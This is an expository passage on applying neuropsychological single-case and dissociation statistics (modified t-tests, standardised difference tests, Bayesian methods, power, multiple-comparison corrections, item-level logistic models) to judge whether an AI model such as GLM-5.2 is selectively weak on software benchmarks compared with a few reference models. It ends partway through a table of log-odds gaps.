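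A significant gap doesn't show which of the two scores is unusual, so McIntosh keeps the tests on the individual tasks as extra information. He warns against using them to sort dissociations into classical and strong, because the outcome may be too uncertain to support a theory. The classical label still depends on a non-significant result for the second task, which may just reflect a small sample. He prefers to report the size of the gap.

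It is easy to follow only part of McIntosh's advice. In *Contribution of cognitive and bodily navigation cues*, Tuena, Riva and colleagues (2022) used his criteria to compare a man who had Parkinson's disease and visual hallucinations with five patients who had Parkinson's but no hallucinations. Everyone had to remember where objects were in a virtual arena, using either a landmark or the surrounding wall. They reported a "classical dissociation", the label McIntosh had advised against.

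They also wrote that the method requires at least five controls. Earlier simulations showed an acceptable false positive rate with five, but that number does not guarantee any particular power. CAISI's comparison includes only three American models.

### What a double dissociation adds

In a *double dissociation*, one case is abnormally worse on X than on Y and another is abnormally worse on Y than on X. The second case helps rule out the explanation that one category is simply harder. If software tasks demand more of whatever a model lacks, weaker models will tend to fall behind on software first, and a single dissociation may reflect only that. A difference in difficulty of this kind can't explain a model that is comparatively good at software and poor at science.

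But the second case must meet the same statistical standard as the first. In *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) complain that researchers often identify double dissociations from subjective impressions of "high" and "low" performance, without calculating how likely such a pattern is by chance. Bates and colleagues calculate that probability from the correlation between the two measures.

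The number of models tested also matters. Suppose an evaluator tests 30 ordinary models for a gap between two categories, using a valid two-tailed test with a threshold of 0.05. If the results are independent, there is a 28% chance of at least one false dissociation in each direction. An evaluator who reported only one such model from each direction would appear to have found a double dissociation.

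### Testing the gap in raw points

If both categories use the same scale, the modified t-test works on the gap as it does on a single score. Rittmo and McIntosh give the formula for this *unstandardised difference test*:

$$t_{n-1} = \frac{(y_1^* - \bar{y}_1) - (y_2^* - \bar{y}_2)}{\sqrt{\left(s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2 s_1 s_2 r\right)\frac{n+1}{n}}}$$

The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two categories, and $r$ is the correlation between them in the reference sample. The expression in the inner brackets is the variance of the references' gaps. A positive correlation makes this variance smaller.

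An evaluator who has every model's scores on both benchmarks can subtract one score from the other for each model, without needing the correlation. PortBench minus FrontierScience is −32.8 points for GLM-5.2, −2.9 for Mythos Preview, −18.8 for Opus 4.8 and −1.0 for GPT-5.5. The three reference models have a mean gap of −7.6 and an SD of 9.8, so GLM-5.2's gap is 25.2 points below their mean. Dividing that difference by 9.8 × √(4/3) gives t = −2.24 on two degrees of freedom, and the one-tailed p-value of about 0.08 is not low enough to claim a dissociation.

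Even this result overstates the evidence for a special weakness. The test treats a point on PortBench as equal to a point on FrontierScience, but the references are spread over 19 points on PortBench and only 4 on FrontierScience. PortBench contributes 96% of the sum of the two variances, so the test of the gap nearly repeats the test on PortBench alone, which gave t = −2.54.

### Putting both scores on one scale

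The usual remedy is to express each score in reference SDs before subtracting. Payne and Jones proposed this version in 1957:

$$z = \frac{z_1^* - z_2^*}{\sqrt{2 - 2r}}$$

Here $z_1^*$ and $z_2^*$ are the case's two z-scores, and the denominator is the SD of the difference between two standardised scores with correlation $r$. Large gaps are much rarer when the correlation is high. If the population values are known, 24% of the population has a gap of at least one SD in a given direction when the two categories are uncorrelated, 16% when the correlation is 0.5, and 1.3% when it is 0.9.

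GLM-5.2's z-scores are −2.93 on PortBench and −2.75 on FrontierScience. Scores on the two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.49 among the references, so Payne and Jones's z for the difference is only −0.18. By this measure, GLM-5.2 is no weaker at software than at science.

As a significance test, the formula has the same fault as the ordinary z-score when the sample is small. Correcting it is harder than correcting the test of a single score. Dividing by a sample SD turns each score into a t-distributed quantity, and the difference between two correlated quantities of this kind does not follow a t distribution. In 2004, Garthwaite and Crawford found a denominator that makes the result approximately t-distributed:

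$$\psi = \frac{z_1^* - z_2^*}{\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}\left[(2-2r) + \frac{2(1-r^2)}{n-1} + \frac{(5+c^2)(1-r^2)}{2(n-1)^2} + \frac{r(1+c^2)(1-r^2)}{2(n-1)^2}\right]}}$$

This is the basis of the *revised standardised difference test*. The quantity $c$ is the critical t-value for the chosen threshold. To get a p-value, the user sets $\psi$ equal to $c$, solves the resulting quadratic equation in $c^2$, and looks up $c$ in a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The first term in the square brackets comes from Payne and Jones, and the other three are corrections that shrink as the reference sample grows.

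With three references, the corrections add up to more than the original term. The clearest case is PortBench against GPQA Diamond, where GLM-5.2's z-scores are −2.93 and −0.74 and the correlation is 0.77. The original term there is 0.47, and the corrections are 0.41, 0.39 and 0.14. The next table shows how the corrections change the one-tailed p-values for both pairs of benchmarks, calculated from CAISI's scores.

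| Pair | Unstandardised test | Payne and Jones's z | Revised standardised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench and FrontierScience | t = −2.24, p = 0.08 | z = −0.18, p = 0.43 | t = −0.10, p = 0.46 |
| PortBench and GPQA Diamond | t = −2.84, p = 0.052 | z = −3.21, p = 0.0007 | t = −1.60, p = 0.13 |

For the second pair, an evaluator using Payne and Jones's formula would report that fewer than one comparable model in a thousand has such a gap, but under the revised test the figure is about one in eight. The gap is 2.2 reference SDs and would have to be about 4.7 to be significant. Choosing GPQA Diamond also makes a dissociation easier to find, and an evaluator who picked it after seeing the scores would need to allow for the other comparisons available.

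### A correlation from three models

All the standardised tests need the correlation between the two categories, and three reference models provide almost no information about it. If two categories are unrelated and their scores are normally distributed, three models drawn at random will show a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, 29% of the time. About two thirds of the time, the correlation will be at least as strong as the 0.49 for PortBench and FrontierScience. A correlation from three points is significantly different from zero at the 0.05 level only if it is stronger than 0.997. The standard formula for its confidence interval can't be used with three points, because it divides by $\sqrt{n-3}$, which is zero.

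This uncertainty can change the conclusion. If the true correlation between PortBench and GPQA Diamond were zero and GLM-5.2's z-scores stayed the same, the revised test's p-value would be 0.21. With a correlation of 0.95 it would be 0.053, and with 0.99 it would be 0.02. The revised test allows for some error in the correlation, but it still starts from the sample value.

An evaluator could estimate the correlation from a larger set of models with scores on both benchmarks, but those models would have to resemble the reference population. A set ranging from very weak to very strong models will usually show a higher correlation than a set of close competitors, and using the higher value would make ordinary gaps between the two scores look abnormal.

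### Models far outside the reference range

The revised test's false positive rate stays low only when the case is not too extreme, which matters for evaluators who compare a model with much stronger or much weaker ones. Rittmo and McIntosh report simulations from 2007 in which the case had no true gap between the two tasks. The false positive rate began to climb when the case was more than 2 SDs from the mean on both tasks, and it reached nearly 35% at 8 SDs on both.

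Errors in the two sample SDs distort the gap between a model's z-scores more the further the model is from the mean. Suppose a model's true position is 8 SDs below the mean in both categories. If the sample SD is 10% too small in one category and 10% too large in the other, the model's z-scores are −8.9 and −7.3, a false gap of 1.6 SDs. For a model 1 SD below the mean, the same errors produce a gap of only 0.2. The revised test doesn't account for this because its denominator doesn't grow with the model's distance from the mean.

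With only three references, if scores in the two categories are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the ratio of their sample SDs will be off by a factor of at least two in 40% of samples. A model that is equally bad at everything could then easily appear to have a selective weakness.

GLM-5.2 is almost 3 estimated SDs below the mean on both PortBench and FrontierScience. The distance can be much larger when the references score almost the same. On PUMaC 2024, for example, their SD is 0.7 points, so the 5–10% that GLM-5.2 loses without its developer's prompt would put it about 9 or more SDs below the mean.

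### The Bayesian standardised test

It is also difficult to put a confidence interval around the revised test's estimate of how rare a gap is. This was one reason to develop a Bayesian alternative, which Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Comparison of a single case to a control or normative sample*, introduced along with the Bayesian test for a single score. It extends the same idea to two scores and repeats four steps thousands of times:

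1. Draw plausible values for the two population SDs and the correlation, using an *inverse Wishart distribution*, the equivalent for several variables of the chi-squared draw in the single-score test.
2. Draw plausible values for the two population means.
3. Convert the case's scores to z-scores with these values and apply Payne and Jones's formula, which is correct when the population values are known.
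4. Find the share of a normal distribution beyond the result.

The shares give a p-value and a credible interval, as in the single-score test. Each round uses different SDs, so the gap between the z-scores varies more from round to round when the case is far from the mean. The revised test doesn't account for this extra variation.

Choosing a prior is harder than it is for one score. A traditional vague prior works well for the SDs but less well for the correlation. Crawford, Garthwaite and Ryan (2011), in *Comparing a single case to a control sample*, tried an alternative that statisticians had recommended for pairs of variables. Its intervals were too narrow, so the test gave too many false positives. They corrected this by treating the sample as if it had one fewer member, and strongly recommend the resulting "calibrated" prior.

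For the recommended test, the software draws from an inverse Wishart distribution with $n-2$ degrees of freedom, where $n$ is the number of references. With two scores, that distribution requires more than one degree of freedom, so the test needs at least four references and cannot be run on CAISI's three American models. With the traditional prior, three references are enough.

Crawford's web page *Bayesian Single-Case Methods* describes a "belt and braces" option in his software, which reports a dissociation only if both the Bayesian test and the revised test are significant. This reduces the risk of a false positive but also lowers statistical power.

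### When the tests were applied to face blindness

People with *developmental prosopagnosia* have had severe trouble recognising faces all their lives, with no known brain damage. Many studies had reported that some of them recognise other objects normally, and researchers used this as evidence that face recognition is a separate ability. Gerlach and colleagues knew of no case that met the 2003 criteria, so they tested 10 people with the condition and 20 controls of similar age, gender and education.

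The object tests were deliberately hard. In one, participants had to distinguish real objects from invented ones, such as half a wolf joined to half a donkey. The pictures appeared as ordinary drawings, black silhouettes and fragments. Another tested memory for cars in the same way that a standard test measures memory for faces. The team also measured response times, because a person can reach normal accuracy by working abnormally slowly. They found this pattern in the strongest earlier evidence for a dissociation, a study of seven people. The two who had normal accuracy on every other kind of object were slow on several kinds.

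The researchers applied the Bayesian difference test to PP07 and PP27, the only two participants who performed normally on all the object tests. The percentages, given with 95% credible intervals, estimate how much of the healthy population would have a more extreme gap in the same direction.

| Participant | Faces compared with silhouettes | Faces compared with cars |
|---|---|---|
| PP07 | p = 0.27; 14% (2 to 35%) | p = 0.06; 3% (0.04 to 13%) |
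| PP27 | p = 0.07; 4% (0.2 to 13%) | p = 0.71; 35% (7 to 71%) |

Neither participant met the criteria on either comparison. A conventional analysis would have classified both as selectively impaired because their scores were abnormal on faces and normal on everything else.

The results were close to the threshold, however. The p-values are about twice the percentages, so they appear to be two-tailed. The hypothesis was that participants would do worse on faces than on objects, and a one-tailed test would have found a dissociation for each participant on one of the two comparisons, though a different one for each.

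The 2003 criteria for a classical dissociation also limited the search to people with no object deficits. PP10 was 3.3 SDs below the control mean on faces and 0.8 below it on cars. That gap of 2.5 SDs is not much smaller than PP07's 2.9, but PP10 had a deficit on silhouettes, and the study reports no difference test for PP10. Under McIntosh's revision, the silhouette deficit would not have ruled PP10 out.

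The results for the whole group suggest that difficulty recognising faces is associated with difficulty recognising objects. On average, people with prosopagnosia were worse than controls at recognising silhouettes and cars, although only two of the nine who took the car test had an individually significant deficit. Those with worse memory for faces also tended to be worse at recognising degraded objects, with a correlation of 0.87 for silhouettes (eight people) and 0.78 for fragments (ten people). Both correlations were close to zero among the controls.

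Gerlach and colleagues think two unrelated deficits would be unlikely to vary together so closely. They also note that this evidence, unlike a dissociation, does not depend on how a particular control group happened to perform. But the samples are very small, and the 95% interval for the second correlation runs from 0.26 to 0.98. A general difficulty with demanding visual tests could also produce the same pattern.

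The researchers accept that these people have far more trouble with faces than with other objects in everyday life. They call this a difference of degree, and note that an impairment is "selective" only relative to a partly arbitrary cut-off.

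## When does a small reference sample mislead?

Neither PP07 nor PP27 had a significant dissociation with 20 controls, and GLM-5.2 has no significant deficit on PortBench with three references. A test with few references will often miss a real weakness, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence that the case has none.

### How large a weakness has to be

Rittmo and McIntosh calculate the power of the modified t-test by supposing that the case comes from a second population, which has the same SD as the reference population but a mean that is $D$ SDs lower. The t-statistic then follows a non-central t distribution, and the power is the share of that distribution below the test's cut-off:

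$$\text{power} = P\left(T_{n-1,\,\delta} < t_{0.05,\,n-1}\right), \qquad \delta = -\frac{D}{\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}}$$

Here $t_{0.05,\,n-1}$ is the value that cuts off the lowest 5% of the ordinary t distribution. With three references and a true deficit of 2 SDs, the cut-off is −2.92 and $\delta$ is only −1.73, so a typical result is not significant. The power figures in the table come from this formula.

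| References | SDs below the sample mean needed for one-tailed p < 0.05 | Power, true deficit of 2 SDs | Power, 3 SDs | Power, 4 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.37 | 32% | 53% | 71% |
| 5 | 2.34 | 45% | 73% | 91% |
| 10 | 1.92 | 55% | 84% | 97% |
| 28 | 1.73 | 61% | 89% | 99% |
| Unlimited | 1.64 | 64% | 91% | 99% |

With unlimited references, the evaluator knows the population's mean and SD exactly, and the cut-off is 1.64 SDs below the mean. The case's own mean is 2 SDs below the population's, and its score still varies around that mean with the same SD as the population. The score therefore falls below the cut-off 64% of the time.

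More participants can bring the power of a group comparison close to 100%, but the population's spread limits the power of a single-case comparison, and more participants do not narrow that spread. McIntosh describes these constraints as "hard upper limits on power". According to Rittmo and McIntosh's software, each control beyond the fifteenth adds less than half a percentage point of power to detect a 2-SD deficit.

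Dissociations are no easier to detect. In one of Rittmo and McIntosh's examples, a case scores 2 SDs below the mean on one task and 0.5 SDs above it on another, and the tasks correlate at 0.5. With 15 controls, the revised standardised difference test detects this gap 60% of the time. Unlimited controls would raise that to only 71%.

With three references, a true deficit must be about 4.6 SDs to have an 80% chance of being detected. If the SD on PortBench is 10.6 points, a deficit that large would put the true score near 24%. GLM-5.2 could therefore have a real and substantial weakness even though its p-value is 0.063.

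### Does the limit apply to a model that can be rerun?

The 64% limit depends on the assumption that the case varies as much as the references do. This is reasonable for a stroke patient, who might have scored anywhere in the healthy range before his stroke, and usually nobody measured where. If he started 1 SD above the mean and the stroke lowered his score by 2 SDs, he is now only 1 SD below the mean, and adding more controls won't make his score look abnormal.

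An evaluator can measure an AI model's score precisely by running the model many times, on the same tasks or on new ones. Suppose "a deficit of 2 SDs" means that the model's true score is 2 SDs below the population mean. The model's measured score then varies only through measurement error. With an unlimited reference sample, the evaluator would detect the deficit every time, because 2 SDs is beyond the cut-off of 1.64.

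All the remaining uncertainty comes from the references. The modified t-test flags a model exactly 2 SDs below the mean 30% of the time with three references, 43% with five, 60% with ten, 83% with 28 and about 98% with 100. So for AI models, using more than 15 references can be well worth it if enough comparable models exist.

The same limit applies when the claim is about a cause. Suppose a developer removes virology papers from a model's training data and wants to know whether this lowered its biology score by 2 SDs. Nobody knows what the model would have scored had the papers been kept, so its starting point is as uncertain as the patient's. Training a second copy on the full data would help much more than adding other companies' models to the reference sample.

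### More trials and more cases

Analysing every trial instead of one average per person may also increase power. *Bayesian Multilevel Single Case Models using ‘Stan’* presents a model that does this and compares it with Crawford's t-test in simulations with 5, 15 and 30 controls. The model's developers conclude that it is ten times more reliable than the t-test, and point out that it can provide evidence that there is no difference, which a non-significant t-test can't do.

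Rittmo and McIntosh tested a related method, a mixed model fitted to repeated measurements, in a very small simulation. It seemed somewhat better at finding dissociations than the revised standardised difference test, but it produced an extremely high false positive rate when the simulated case was severely impaired on both tasks and had no real gap between them. They recommend averaging the trials and using a Bayesian test.

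Researchers can also combine several cases. Mitchell, McIntosh and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of visually guided reaching in prodromal Alzheimer’s disease*, planned a study of whether people in the early stages of the disease reach inaccurately for objects they see only in peripheral vision. They aimed to recruit 24 controls and two groups of 24 patients, and warned that the tests could miss subtle deficits in individuals. They therefore planned to count the patients with a deficit and use a binomial test to check whether there were more than chance would explain. With a false positive rate of 5% per patient, chance alone would produce an average of 1.2 deficits among 24 patients, and four or more would be significant.

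An evaluator who suspects that a whole group of models is weak at software could also apply a binomial test to the models' individual results. But that test assumes the results are independent, and they aren't, because every model is compared with the same references. If those references happen to be unusually strong, all the models look weak together. For two unrelated ordinary models, the gaps to the mean of $n$ shared references have a correlation of $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.04 with 24 references and 0.25 with three. The individual tests also share one estimate of the SD. With three references, the binomial test would therefore label too many groups "weak".

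### When everyone scores near 100%

When a test becomes too easy for the models taking it, their scores cluster near the maximum and the SD shrinks. Suppose three references solve 55, 55 and 54 of the 55 problems in PUMaC 2024. Their SD is 0.58 problems. A model that solves 52 then has t = −4.0 and p = 0.029, so its deficit is significant even though it is fewer than three problems below the reference mean.

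The modified t-test does not necessarily produce many false positives here. If four equally able models each have an independent 97% chance of solving each problem, the test flags the fourth about 6% of the time, even if the evaluator counts any score below three identical reference scores as a deficit. But a small p-value means the score is rare, and readers may take it to mean that the gap is large. Stating the gap in problems or percentage points next to the z-score prevents this misreading.

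Evaluators can also convert each score to *log odds*, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. This stretches the top of the scale, where going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures. On the actual PUMaC scores, the conversion raises GLM-5.2's p-value from 0.084 to 0.107. The conversion fails when a model gets everything right, as GPT-5.5 did on OTIS AIME, because the failure rate is then zero and can't be divided by.

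A test can also hide a weakness when models score near its maximum. GLM-5.2 and the American models all scored 95% or higher on CAISI's three mathematics tests, which left little room for differences between them to appear. Harder problems might have separated them. An evaluator who compares raw scores on a mathematics test like these with raw scores on PortBench will tend to conclude that any weaker model has a special problem with software.

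### When scores have a long lower tail

Scores near a ceiling rarely follow a normal distribution, because most models bunch near the top while a few trail far behind. *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* (Crawford, Garthwaite and colleagues, 2006) simulated populations with heavier tails than the normal distribution, some of which were also *skewed*, with one tail longer than the other. Heavy tails alone raised the modified t-test's false positive rate only modestly in small and medium samples, and lowered it below the nominal rate in larger ones. Heavy tails combined with skew raised false positive rates much more in small samples, to as high as 9.96% for the modified t-test and 14.31% for the z-score at a nominal rate of 5%.

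A small reference sample can mislead because it often misses the tail. Suppose four fifths of comparable models score about 97% on a test, with a standard deviation (SD) of about one point, and the remaining fifth score about 85%. Three randomly chosen references all come from the upper group 51% of the time. If the model being tested comes from the lower group, it then appears to be about 12 SDs below the mean. Both happen in about 10% of comparisons, and the evaluator reports an extreme deficit even though one in five comparable models scores that low. With 28 references, the sample would miss the lower group entirely only about once in 500 attempts.

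### Looking through many categories

If a model is ordinary on all nine of CAISI's capability benchmarks and the results are independent, testing each benchmark at the 0.05 level with a valid test has a 37% chance of finding at least one false deficit. The model's worst result will be about 1.5 SDs below the population mean on average, so a report that highlights the worst category will nearly always show an apparent weakness. Positive correlations between benchmarks reduce the 37% but do not remove the problem.

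The number of possible dissociations grows faster than the number of benchmarks. Nine benchmarks form 36 pairs, and testing each pair at the 0.05 level would produce 1.8 false dissociations on average for an ordinary model.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. For nine benchmarks the threshold becomes 0.05/9, or 0.0056, which keeps the chance of any false deficit at or below 5% whether or not the tests are independent. With three references, a model has to be 10.9 sample SDs below their mean to reach that threshold. On PortBench even a score of 0% would give p = 0.014, so no result could count as a deficit after the correction.

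Evaluators who can accept a few errors among their findings can control the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the expected share of false results among those they report. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure works as follows:

1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value in position $i$ with $0.05 \times i/m$. For nine benchmarks, the thresholds are 0.0056, 0.0111, 0.0167 and so on up to 0.05.
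3. Find the last p-value that is at or below its threshold, and report that result and all those before it.

None of GLM-5.2's nine p-values from the modified t-test passes, since the smallest is 0.063. But the six smallest p-values from z-scores are 0.002, 0.003, 0.007, 0.008, 0.010 and 0.028, and the procedure accepts all six because the sixth is below its threshold of 0.033. A correction for multiple tests assumes that each p-value is valid, so it can't fix p-values calculated as if three references were the whole population.

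In *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017) compared 19 patients whose frontal and temporal lobes were degenerating with 19 controls. In one task, patients chose which of two consequences better fitted a social act. Some consequences were short-term, such as an employee's angry reply, and others were long-term, such as a lower standard of living. In another task, patients chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a social concept such as "adventurous". The researchers applied a strict correction, dividing 0.05 by the number of patients, and so required p < 0.0026 for each dissociation.

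Five patients were selectively worse at long-term than short-term consequences, and one showed the reverse. Six were selectively worse at social concepts than long-term consequences, and one showed the reverse. The correction counted the 19 patients but not the two comparisons for each, which gave a threshold of 0.0026. Dividing by all 38 tests would have given 0.0013. Still, a valid test at 0.0026 would produce only about 0.1 false dissociations on average in 38 tests, far fewer than the 13 reported.

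The bigger uncertainty is whether the test was valid for these patients. Zahn and colleagues used the revised standardised difference test, which produces too many false positives when a case is far below the mean on both tasks. Some of their patients may have been that far below, because they were looking for gaps between two impaired scores. Dividing the threshold by 19 doesn't correct for the extra false positives.

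Strict thresholds also reduce power. For a single score with 19 controls, lowering the one-tailed threshold from 0.05 to 0.0026 moves the cut-off from 1.8 to 3.3 SDs below the mean. The chance of detecting a true 2-SD deficit falls from 59% to about 15%.

The easiest remedy is to name the category before testing the model, so that there is only one test to correct for. Retesting the worst category with new items is a weaker safeguard. It shows whether the low score was bad luck with the original items, but even an ordinary model is better at some things than others, so its worst category will probably score low on new items too.

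### Who the references are

The modified t-test assumes that the references are a random sample from the population of interest. Real samples rarely are, even in neuropsychology. Zahn and colleagues excluded three of their 25 healthy volunteers for abnormal results on a general cognitive test and three more for abnormal brain scans. The remaining 19 were 61 years old on average, while the patients were 67, so age could account for part of a patient's shortfall. The researchers checked for effects of age and education when they compared the two groups.

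AI evaluators often choose the best available models as references, which raises the references' mean score and narrows their spread. Suppose an evaluator uses the top three of a population of 30 models whose scores are normally distributed. On average, these three score 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4 SDs above the population mean. Against references at those positions, an average model has t = −4.2 and p = 0.026. The evaluator has shown that the model doesn't belong among the leaders, but it is not unusually weak among the 30.

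Adding DeepSeek V4 Pro to the three American reference models roughly halves GLM-5.2's z-score on PortBench. It also moves t from −2.54 to −1.26 and raises the p-value from 0.063 to about 0.15, despite the extra degree of freedom. The p-value also rises from 0.070 to 0.20 on FrontierScience and from 0.087 to 0.21 on SWE-Bench Verified. The three American models are a suitable reference for a claim about the American frontier, but a claim about advanced models in general needs a broader sample.

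Removing a reference can have an even larger effect. Mitchell and colleagues planned to replace any control with an outlying score, because such a score might indicate an undetected abnormality and would reduce power by inflating the SD. Their rule estimates the SD as 1.48 times the controls' median distance from their median score, and excludes anyone more than 2.5 estimated SDs from that median. They expected to exclude fewer than one of 24 controls on average.

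The same rule would exclude Opus 4.8 from the PortBench references. Its score is 17.3 points below the median of 78.0%, while the median distance from that median is only 2.1 points. With Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as the only references, GLM-5.2's p-value falls to 0.015, and the evaluator would report a significant deficit. But the rule discards one score in 39% of samples even when all three come from the same normal distribution, so the exclusion is no evidence that Opus 4.8 is a bad reference.

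Larger samples are sometimes available. CAISI used results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks to estimate overall capability over time. An evaluator could take reference models from such a collection, but it includes several generations of models, and the older ones would widen the spread.

### When the references are related

Models from one developer share data and methods. Models can also be related through *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs and may pick up its gaps. Related reference models tend to have similar scores, so their standard deviation understates how much models in general vary. Their mean is also less reliable, because whatever they share shifts all their scores in the same direction.

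Suppose half of the variance in scores lies between families of models and half within them, and all the references come from one family while the case comes from another. With three references, the modified t-test's false positive rate is then 10% instead of 5%. Adding references from the same family raises the rate to 15% with ten and 16% with 28, because the test counts each one as independent information about the whole population. If the case belongs to the same family as the references, the test works properly, but only for deciding whether the case is abnormal within that family.

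CAISI's scores suggest that a shared developer is a poor guide to how similar two models are. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are 19.4 points apart on PortBench, while Mythos Preview is 2.1 points from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro come from different Chinese companies, but their scores are within 2.1 points of each other on all seven of CAISI's software, science and mathematics benchmarks.

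Shared data or methods could explain that last pattern, but two independent models could also just happen to be about equally capable. Average scores can't separate these explanations, because two models can both score 42% while failing on different tasks. With item-level data, an evaluator could check whether the two models fail on the same tasks, and give the same wrong answers, more often than the tasks' difficulty would explain.

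## How can a special weakness be told apart from lower ability overall?

A weaker model scores lower on almost every benchmark, and the gap is larger on some than on others. GLM-5.2 trails the three American references by 31 points on PortBench and by 6 on FrontierScience, but lower general ability could explain both gaps. The difference tests from neuropsychology use one average score per category. With item-level data, evaluators can instead estimate how many items in a category a model of a given general ability should solve, and check whether the tested model solves fewer.

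### Error bars from individual items

For items marked right or wrong, Miller estimates the standard error of a score $\bar{s}$ on $n$ independent items as $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$. A model that solves 60 of 100 items has a standard error of 4.9 points. When two models take the same items, the standard error of the gap between them also depends on $r$, the correlation between their item scores:

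$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If $r$ were 0.5 for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 on PortBench, the standard error of their 19-point gap would fall from 6.0 to 4.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval would narrow from 7–31 points to about 11–27. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 paper by Wang showing that paired comparisons can be several times more powerful than unpaired ones.

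Related items need a correction in the other direction. If items come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, Miller adds a term for each pair of items within a cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs } i,k} d_i\,d_k$$

Here $d_i$ is the score on item $i$ minus the average score, and the sum covers every pair of items in the same cluster. The added term is positive when a model tends to get the items in a cluster all right or all wrong. The correction raised the standard error by 10% on RACE-H, a reading test, but by 88% on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages.

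Some evaluators try to remove run-to-run noise by setting a model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Miller advises against this. In one of his examples, the model's chance of answering correctly on a true-or-false test is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. At zero temperature, the model always gets a given item right or always gets it wrong. The variance between items, which repeated runs cannot reduce, then triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

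These standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialised benchmarks are too small for this approximation to hold. If a model solves all 20 items on a test, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if its true success rate were certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. For a model that solves 20 out of 20, both intervals have a lower limit of about 84%.

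In simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a common alternative that resamples the data, also produced intervals that were too narrow. When the questions came in clusters, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at every sample size.

The problem is worse for claims about categories, because each category contains only part of a benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues note that FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Two problems are too few to provide good evidence about a branch of mathematics, however the error bars are calculated.

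### Which items does the claim cover?

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) wrote *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs. They distinguish two things a score can estimate. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the exact items in the benchmark, and *generalised accuracy* is its performance on all similar items.

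Running a model repeatedly on the same items can make an estimate of its benchmark accuracy as precise as the evaluator likes. Estimates of generalised accuracy have wider error bars because they also depend on which items the test's designers chose. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A claim that a model is weak at software is about generalised accuracy, because it covers more than the particular programs in PortBench.

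The report recommends *generalised linear mixed models* for estimating it. A mixed model treats some quantities, such as each named AI model's ability, as fixed unknowns and others, such as item difficulties, as random draws from a population. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, mixed models gave narrower error bars than simple averages when the researchers tested 22 language models on three benchmarks, but required more assumptions.

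Mixed models can also show where the noise comes from. Some of the tested AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on the table questions were more consistent from run to run than on the logic questions, but varied more from one question to the next. Adding new table questions would therefore improve the precision of the table score more than adding runs.

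### Writing the weakness as a term in the model

Percentage points are a poor scale for comparing the gap between two models across categories. Suppose one model is weaker than another by one unit of log odds on every item. In a category where the stronger model scores 50%, the weaker one scores 27%, a gap of 23 points. In a category where the stronger one scores 95%, the gap is only 7.5 points. An evaluator who looked at percentages would see a special weakness in the harder category, even though the difference in ability was the same in both.

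A *logistic model* avoids this by working in log odds. One that includes a special weakness can be written as

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \theta_i - \kappa_c - b_j + w_{ic}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that model $i$ solves item $j$, which belongs to category $c$. The other terms are:

- $\theta_i$, the model's overall ability.
- $\kappa_c$, the average difficulty of the category for all models.
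- $b_j$, how much harder the item is than the rest of its category.
- $w_{ic}$, the *model-by-category effect*, which is how much better or worse the model does in the category than its ability and the category's difficulty predict.

A special weakness is a negative $w_{ic}$. To separate this effect from the other terms, the analyst requires the $w$ values to average zero across each model's categories and across the models in each category. With only two categories, such as software and science, a model's two effects are therefore equal and opposite, so the analyst cannot tell from the data whether the model is unusually bad at software or unusually good at science.

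The category term $\kappa_c$ prevents the common mistake of treating a category that is hard for models in general as one model's special weakness. In NIST's results, the chemistry questions in GPQA Diamond were particularly difficult for the 22 models. A model that scores worse in chemistry than in physics may therefore have no special weakness, because the gap could come entirely from $\kappa_c$. The question writers' own difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so human judgement is not a good substitute for testing many models.

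Some published mixed models have no term for a language model's performance on a particular question. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares several language models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on yes-or-no questions about 200 scientific papers. Its formula has a term for each language model, question and paper, but not for how a given model does on a given question. It therefore assumes that one model's advantage over another, in log odds, is the same on every question. Such an analysis can show that a model is worse overall, but not that it is especially weak on a particular question.

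An earlier paper, *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023), does test such an interaction, but between models and answer formats rather than between models and categories. Seven language models answered comprehension questions in two settings, one of which let them answer at any length. Adding a model-by-setting term improved the fit significantly (chi-square of 43.4 on 6 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001). Most, but not all, of the models did worse when they could answer at any length. The test shows that the seven models did not all respond to the format in the same way, but not that any one of them responded abnormally.

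### Real on these items, or unusual among models?

The same distinction matters for GLM-5.2. Without item-level data, converting its average scores to log odds gives a rough estimate of the selective effect.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2, log odds | Reference mean, log odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | −0.34 | 1.03 | −1.37 |
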